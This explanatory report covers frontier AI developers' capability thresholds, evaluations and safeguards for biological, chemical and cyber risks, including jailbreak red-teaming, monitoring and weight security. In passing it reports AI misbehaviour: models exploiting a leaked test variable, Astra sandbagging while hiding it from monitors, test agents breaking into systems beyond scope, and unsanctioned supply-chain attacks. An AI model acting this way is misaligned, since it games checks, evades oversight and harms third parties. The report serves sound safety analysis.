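The most informative test of the weapons tripwire would be to ask amateurs to make and release a weapon, some with the AI model and some without, but nobody can run that experiment. Karnofsky describes a safer version in which volunteers carry out laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. Such a study takes time and money, so developers could first run it with a human expert giving advice by text message. The messages would show where amateurs need help, and developers could use them to write quick test questions for a model. When he wrote, most tests were simpler and only checked whether a model could answer questions about biology or chemistry.

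Easy tests are informative mainly when models fail them. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be a good laboratory coach, but one that answers them well might still coach poorly. Testers may also miss an ability because they used the wrong prompt or gave the model too few tools, or mistake memory of similar questions in the training data for ability.

Companies try to allow for this by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach those levels before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, but the company abandoned that figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise number.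 According to Anthropic (2026), its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer.

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability level such as High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September 2026, describes the biology tests. For the High level, OpenAI assumes that amateurs mainly lack laboratory skills, including tacit knowledge, the practical knowledge that people rarely write down. It gave Astra four sets of questions about solving problems in the laboratory. Three of the indicative thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The threshold for tacit knowledge is the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would earn.

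| Questions about | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model's training may stop it from giving answers it could otherwise give. On tacit knowledge, Astra passes the threshold only if its many refusals count as correct. Better safety training can therefore raise a model's danger score. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to more frequent refusals, not to greater ability.

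Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those tests, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, may be saturated. A test is saturated when the best models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them or show how close they are to the real danger. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. It also retired both of its cybersecurity tests for the High level because they were saturated.

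For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI retired two tests for other reasons. In one, a model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the instructions left this out. OpenAI found in the test records that some intermediate versions of its models had worked it out from an environment variable, a setting that programs on the test computer can read, whose name contained "single_true". The leak made the test easier, but the final version of Astra scored zero against a threshold of 30%. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20%, so the zero is hard to interpret as a measure of biological skill.

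In the other retired test, models had to design DNA sequences that particular proteins would bind to strongly. A separate AI model graded each design by predicting how well it would work, and nobody checked the results in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that it would become hard to tell whether a model was better at biology or had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

OpenAI added three tests based on unpublished laboratory data and kept one older test. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. That conclusion depends on provisional thresholds, which the company set after discussing them internally and consulting outside experts. It also depends on proxies for the dangerous ability, including one test about viruses that infect only bacteria. The results are some evidence that Astra is below the Critical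 level, but they cannot show how far below.

### Acting when nobody can rule it out

When tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, a company can act as if the model has crossed it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra would have gone without the stronger safeguards for another three and a half weeks.

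Google DeepMind includes the same idea in its tracked level for stealth. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Since 2024, Anthropic has required a positive argument that its models are far enough from its thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

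This practice brings the deadline forward. A safeguard becomes due when the tests stop being reassuring, which may happen well before a model is actually dangerous because the tests are easier than the real task. A company that plans only for the date when a model becomes dangerous could find its safeguards due months earlier than it expected. Better tests would give it more time and a better idea of the danger. They would also have to be hard to cheat on, because OpenAI's monitors usually failed to notice when Astra followed instructions to underperform and hide it.

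### Objections to the design

Critics object that the thresholds are too vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High level for biology does not specify whether a model must be able to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. Karnofsky defended loose wording in 2024. He argued that companies might have waited years to publish a policy if they had waited for thorough research. He also argued that models were doing so badly on easy tests that they were below the thresholds on any reasonable reading, but warned that this would stop being true as models improved. Astra has passed three of four tests for the High level, so that defence is now much weaker.

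More precise thresholds are hard to write, however. Anthropic rewrote its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, partly to settle whether AI could cross the threshold while overall progress was steady or slowing. It decided that AI could not, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A second complaint is that the frameworks do not specify the safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to the same critique, that standard would suit any level of danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as setting stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The framework lists claims that the company might try to establish, such as that users cannot get round a model's refusals or that monitors will catch them in time. It does not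 specify how confident the company must be that a claim is true.

Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. Anthropic similarly says it abandoned fixed lists of controls because they were too rigid. These are fair points about technology that changes quickly, but leaving safeguards unspecified makes planning harder, because a company can't estimate how long a safeguard will take to build until it knows roughly what the safeguard is.

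This problem was acute for OpenAI's Critical level. The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for that level and said that OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said that Astra might be Critical. According to the system card, OpenAI strengthened its internal safeguards in the meantime and paused work that did not comply with them.

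The companies also set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough, although laws in California and the European Union now impose some duties on them. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing only when the company thinks a release warrants it. According to the critique, an earlier version promised independent audits, but OpenAI ignored the promise. The critique also predicts that the leadership will do as it likes, whatever the advisory group or the board says.

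OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outsiders a larger role. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, and would have a secure place to work on site. Anthropic must now arrange an outside review of a risk report whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. Without such a request, a review is required only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

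*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. Self-reporting has revealed some failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Outsiders had no comparable way to find failures that the company had missed or chosen not to report. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the argument is good enough.

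## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon requires less of an AI system than most other routes to catastrophe. The person has the intent, buys the materials and does the physical work, so the model only has to provide expertise the person lacks. It doesn't need to work alone for weeks, obtain money or hide anything from its developer. Its advice can even contain mistakes, since a user whose experiment fails can describe what happened and ask again.

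The danger depends on how much of the missing expertise a model can put into words. Some laboratory skill comes only from practice, so a beginner with perfect written instructions may still spoil a sample or misjudge whether a step has worked. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other tools available. A model that gives good advice could provide a lot of uplift if amateurs fail mainly because they don't know what to do, but little if they fail mainly because they lack practice.

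### One threshold for novices, another for experts

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping experts create a new one. OpenAI calls the two levels High and Critical, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2. The current wordings are as follows.

| Company | Novice threshold | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables anyone with a basic relevant technical background to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat ...", or, connected to equipment, can produce a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
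| Anthropic | CB-1: the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: the ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential |

The thresholds are similar but not interchangeable. Anthropic's CB-1 requires that a novice be able to deploy the weapon as well as make it, so a model could in principle reach OpenAI's High level before CB-1. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that runs the laboratory equipment itself. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. A model crosses this threshold if such a team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable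 to those of COVID-19, without the specialist they would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred.

Both companies measure uplift against a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI's baseline for High is unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline keeps the threshold from moving. If a company compared each new model with the latest free alternative, the measured uplift could stay near zero while the total danger grew.

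The thresholds set separate deadlines because they involve different attackers. A developer can do a lot to stop novices by blocking plainly dangerous requests, but an expert can divide a weapons project into questions that look like ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives this as a reason for concern about sophisticated users, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

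The thresholds also require different protection against theft. For the novice threshold, Anthropic recommends that all developers guard against opportunistic theft. For the expert threshold, it recommends security at roughly SL4, a level on the research organisation RAND's scale meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. The expert deadline comes later, but SL4 security takes so long to build that work on it may have to start before work on the novice protections.

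### The novice deadline arrived in 2025

Under its policy in May 2025, Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed unless tests showed that a model was well below it. That month the company released Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), Anthropic measured how much Opus 4 helped people in trials about acquiring biological weapons, asked experts to probe it for dangerous help, and gave it virology problems. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave novices significant uplift, so it activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

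Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in an interview copied by Longterm Wiki that Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. Anthropic's modelling suggested that a user "might" be able to make something like COVID. OpenAI reached the same point on 17 July, when it announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry.

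Anthropic became more confident about the danger over the following year. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, lists Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as having probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic's judgements between then and September were less firm. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it found it "difficult to say" whether Mythos 5 could meaningfully help people with undergraduate-level knowledge make a known weapon. In June, it also judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. OpenAI still describes its High rating for GPT-6 Astra as a precaution.

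### The safeguards that fell due

In October 2024, seven months before the activation, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 and said its teams were already building the safeguards against misuse. The work therefore started more than seven months before the deadline.

Anthropic planned several layers of protection so that one could catch what another missed. Classifiers, AI models that look for dangerous content, would check each question, and each answer as the main model wrote it. In a slower review afterwards, a small, cheap model would check conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to stop them. Customers with a legitimate need could get looser rules after a background check.

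To protect the model's weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access, make that access temporary and allow only approved software on staff computers. It also planned to plant fake weights that would expose an intruder who touched them. Many of its planned security measures were already in place. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Opus 4, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change, which Anthropic called minor, made the deadline easier to meet.

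To test whether GPT-6 Astra would refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI had other AI models write jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which showed whether the defences worked against unfamiliar attacks. In a harder test, the attacker had many attempts and could change its approach after each reply, and Astra passed only if it withheld dangerous help every time. This standard is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both kinds of test, even though OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that protect the public product.

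Refusals can also change after release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, describes a test of 542 biology prompts. The prompts cover the most dangerous topics, research that only verified scientists should get help with, and harmless questions. SecureBio found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. It now repeats the test regularly because a safeguard that works at launch may not work months later.

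Account bans block a user rather than individual messages. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Because these users were scientists, the case is better evidence about the expert threshold than about amateurs.

The safeguards have also hindered legitimate research. Anthropic sells its strongest model to the public as Fable, which has strict biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos, which has looser ones. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions so that it could offer the model to everyone else. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August but continued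 to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A developer can block a whole subject quickly, but needs longer to build a classifier that separates dangerous requests from ordinary research. As late as early November, SecureBio saw the share of acceptable prompts that one Anthropic model answered jump from about 37% to 57%.

### Evidence from the laboratory

The most direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a preregistered trial run between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

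AI made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

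The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. Only four or five people in each group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested only laboratory work. A real attacker would also have to choose a weapon, obtain materials and release the result, and a model might help more with some of those steps. The models tested are now several generations old.

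Even so, the trial is close to a test of OpenAI's High threshold. The participants were novices, the tasks were physical, and the comparison group could search the internet, much as people could in 2021. The models were also from about the same period as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, which had led the companies to act. Results from written tests had been more alarming. On the virology questions that OpenAI uses, experts average 22%, while Astra scores 56%. A model that answers questions about what went wrong in an experiment better than virologists do may still be unable to make a beginner competent in the lab.

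### Was the novice deadline too early?

If Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 in April 2026, as Anthropic believed, and no earlier model had, then Anthropic's ASL-3 protections came about eleven months early. The results from Hong and colleagues are consistent with this. Critics of early action can point to the biologists whose questions went unanswered, and to open-weight models, which follow the best closed models within months and let an attacker avoid a company's safeguards. People may also stop taking a company's warnings seriously if it repeatedly treats models as dangerous on weak evidence.

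One reason to act before there is proof of danger is that proof takes a long time. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. A company that waited for a trial of each model would usually get the results after it had replaced that model. If the trial had found large uplift, the public would already have had access to a dangerous model for months, and thieves might have taken a copy that nobody could recover.

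A catastrophe could also cost far more than the safeguards against it. Suppose a year of safeguards costs $100 million and could prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the damage Karnofsky uses as a cut-off. The safeguards are worth their cost if they have more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing it. For damage in the trillions, one in ten thousand would be enough. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real probability, but a null result from 153 people cannot show that it is below such low thresholds.

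The deadline was probably early, but setting it early was reasonable. An error of eleven months is about the margin a planner would need if the crossing date were uncertain by most of a year. The early start also gave Anthropic time to find faults in its classifiers while a missed jailbreak was less likely to be disastrous. The case for starting early is stronger for weight security, because a company can't undo a theft, than for broad blocking, which hinders researchers every day and which a company can tighten in stages as the evidence grows.

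### How close models are to the expert threshold

Neither company thinks that its current models have crossed the expert threshold. OpenAI currently uses four tests of biological prediction for the Critical level, and GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold on all of them. OpenAI also gave scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three of the tests. The scales differ, so each score should be compared only with its own threshold. For the protein and cell-entry tests, the table gives the better of Astra's two scores, one from the ordinary model and one from a version trained without the usual refusals.

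| What the model must predict | Indicative threshold | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells, of a type used in gene therapy, will package properly | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well certain viruses enter the cells of different animals | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

In the remaining test, on how a virus that infects bacteria evolves, lower scores are better, and Astra's best was 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. Astra clearly improved on Sol only in the protein test, where two more gains of that size would reach the threshold. But the thresholds are provisional, so the distances to them are not a sound basis for a forecast.

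SecureBio's separate tests of Astra suggest that recent progress has been more in carrying out projects than in answering questions. Astra set a record on virology troubleshooting, but it matched Sol on a test about human pathogens and scored lower on another test. When SecureBio asked models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. The same version gave the first answer to earn full credit on a test of evading DNA suppliers' order checks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be efficient or reliable in practice. If later models improve on it, suppliers will need better screening, which will take time to install.

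Anthropic's judgements have sometimes been close. It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, which limited its ability to replace rare experts.

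The wording of the threshold affects these results. In 2025, Anthropic's test was whether a model could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources develop weapons. In May 2026, it changed the test to whether a model could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic called this a clarification, not a substantive change. But a model can speed up a capable team considerably without replacing its best scientist. Mythos 5, as Anthropic describes it, comes close to meeting the 2025 threshold, so the revision may have moved the expert deadline later.

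To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic asked teams of experts to use it on harmless stand-ins for a weapons project, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and another involving rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.

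Mythos 5.2 saved time but lacked sound judgement. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but poor at recognising which ideas were original and which technical details mattered, and placed it below CB-2. The time savings were estimated rather than measured against teams working unaided, so they are weaker evidence about uplift than a randomised trial would be.

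Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants to know what result would have put it above. He describes a run of small improvements and doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises the related problem that the assessment depends on labor-intensive tests. The reviewers knew of no automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May. Expert teams are slow to assemble, but Anthropic released three of these models between the start of September and early November.

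Anthropic has again added safeguards for public users before it has proof that they are needed. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5, although it judges both models to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reserves the version with looser safeguards for organisations that pass the company's checks. Anthropic's preparations against model theft are less complete. It recommends SL4 security for any developer whose model crosses the expert threshold, but its own plan for that threshold promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it designed to stop non-state attackers.

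## Cyberattack capability

An AI model that can break into computer networks could do serious harm if criminals or a hostile state used it, or if it attacked systems by itself because training had given it aims or habits its developer didn't intend. Most protections against misuse need to be in place by release, but the model may be able to attack systems by itself months earlier, as soon as its developer gives it tools and a network connection for training or testing. This early risk has no close equivalent in biology, because a model that knows how to make a virus still needs people or laboratory machines to make one.

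*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems that their testers never meant them to reach. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing login details that someone had left exposed. In one incident, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model therefore doesn't need outstanding skill to cause trouble, though more skill would let it do more damage.

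### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system should prevent, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists. Engineers harden a system by adding protections that make its flaws hard to exploit.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach either capability level by finding and exploiting flaws or by carrying out whole attacks.

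| Level | Finding and exploiting flaws | Carrying out whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations | Automates operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets |
| Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention | Devises and executes new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

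A model rated High removes obstacles that now limit how many attacks a group can run. A model rated Critical could, without human guidance, beat defences that stop most attackers today.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. About six months later, in August, it warned that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, and it confirmed that rating on 1 September. A team that started a nine-month project on Critical safeguards when the first High model appeared would have finished about three months after the warning.

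Planners have also had less time than forecasts suggested. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cut this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then beat the revised projection. If a threshold is three doublings away, the revision alone shortens the time until models reach it from 24 months to about 14.

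Developers can't postpone reaching the threshold simply by leaving hacking out of a model's training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently.

### Astra's scores

OpenAI's first test for Astra was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities during training inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

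Memory may explain part of Astra's perfect score, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text. It also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have memorized.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could work alone for long periods. OpenAI's experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or direction. Astra had the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. It compromised a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary user's account and took control of a hardened operating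 system within 12 hours.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from Irregular, a security lab outside OpenAI that tests AI models. Irregular used 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. The table adds results from Irregular's other tests and two that OpenAI ran.

| Test | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on current software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
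| Long, multi-stage attacks, average success | Irregular | 59% | 27% |
| Short evasion tasks, average success | Irregular | 52% | 51% |
| Exploiting software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, best of four attempts | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in Elite, the hardest group. One of Astra's browser exploits worked only because the test ran without a protective layer that ordinary users have.

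Seven challenges are too few to show that Astra can't do this kind of work. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time. Irregular's difficulty groups are also only a loose guide to how hard a challenge is for AI. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, and Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones.

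### The UK AI Security Institute's network tests

To attack an organisation, an attacker has to exploit individual programs, move between machines, combine several weaknesses and recover from mistakes. AISI tests these skills with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without human help.

In April 2026, AISI reported how AI models performed on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route to its target. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete the attack.

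AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research, has stronger security controls and contains no planted route. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved the range (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin reports the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

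| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. AISI had also never before seen models do original security research in its ranges, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

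Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. Automated security controls protected the network, but no staff watched for intruders. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. Next time, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

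### Whether the evidence fits the Critical label

A model is Critical if it meets either of OpenAI's two conditions. The first requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the public evidence on it is incomplete. OpenAI's experts described two such targets, a browser and an operating system. Irregular's tests also produced zero-days in databases and phones, but no success against fully hardened products. Effort may explain some of this difference, since OpenAI let Astra run for up to 41 hours on one target with dozens of helpers.

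Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, which is carrying out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers its results support for the Critical rating on this point in particular. The setup error weakens that support somewhat, because a model that starts inside skips part of the attack. But there was no planted route, so the models still had to find every later step themselves, which they did in every completed run.

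Neither condition requires a model to avoid detection, which may be Astra's weakest skill. Irregular found that Astra was barely better than Sol at evasion, and nobody was monitoring AISI's network. A good security team might catch Astra early in an attack that succeeded every time in the simulation. OpenAI was right to treat Astra as Critical, because the possible damage is large and the evidence on whole attacks is fairly strong. But the label doesn't establish that Astra could defeat a well-defended, actively monitored organisation.

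### Safeguards for the two pathways

OpenAI plans for three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It considers both misuse by people and actions the model takes without permission. It introduced or strengthened several safeguards for Astra.

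| Source of danger | Safeguards | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves who take the model | Encryption of the weights and tighter control of access to them | During development |
| Customers who misuse it | Training to refuse; classifiers; monitoring across conversations; stricter limits for high-risk accounts; vetting for fuller access | Before release |
| The model acting without permission inside OpenAI | Alignment training; isolated test environments with restricted network access; monitors that can interrupt work; alignment tests before internal use | During development |
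| The model acting without permission while working for a customer | Alignment training; monitors that can pause or stop a task | Before release |

A Critical model needs protection against its own misbehaviour sooner than a High one because training and testing it are already dangerous. To learn a skill, the model repeatedly attempts tasks with real tools before anyone has finished checking how it behaves. A monitor installed at release would not cover these attempts. A model this good at hacking may also get through the barriers meant to contain it. Astra beat 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems, although OpenAI says it has further layers of protection behind that software.

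Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still worked, so OpenAI also needs classifiers and account monitoring. As in biology, users can also disguise a project by dividing it up, in this case across several conversations or accounts, so OpenAI tries to judge the whole operation instead of each request.

Tests for unauthorised actions have given conflicting results. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding system to see whether they would attack it instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI announced that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software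 or suppliers it depends on. OpenAI had added a warning on 9 September that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. Because a model can behave perfectly in one kind of test and badly in another, there is good reason to monitor models during development even when their alignment scores look excellent.

### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers were using AI before there was a Critical model. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC warned on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were using software, designed for authorised security testing, that lets AI agents run much of an attack. They combined it with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

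The most prominent of these tools was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The agents searched more thoroughly and worked faster than people without such tools, and they cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the NCSC expects future tools may be stealthier.

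The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits the broader judgement in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but very likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The autumn attacks are therefore poor evidence about the Critical threshold, but they show that AI far below that level can help attackers who choose badly protected victims. OpenAI's thresholds concern attacks on hardened targets, so an organisation with exposed passwords and unpatched servers faces an earlier deadline than they suggest.

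The NCSC's reassurance may not last. AISI built Zero Energy to follow many standard defensive practices, and both Astra models still got through it. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind in hacking, attackers could have a model with hacking ability similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but without its safeguards, between January and April 2027. These dates are an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that the lag it measured earlier in 2026 doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

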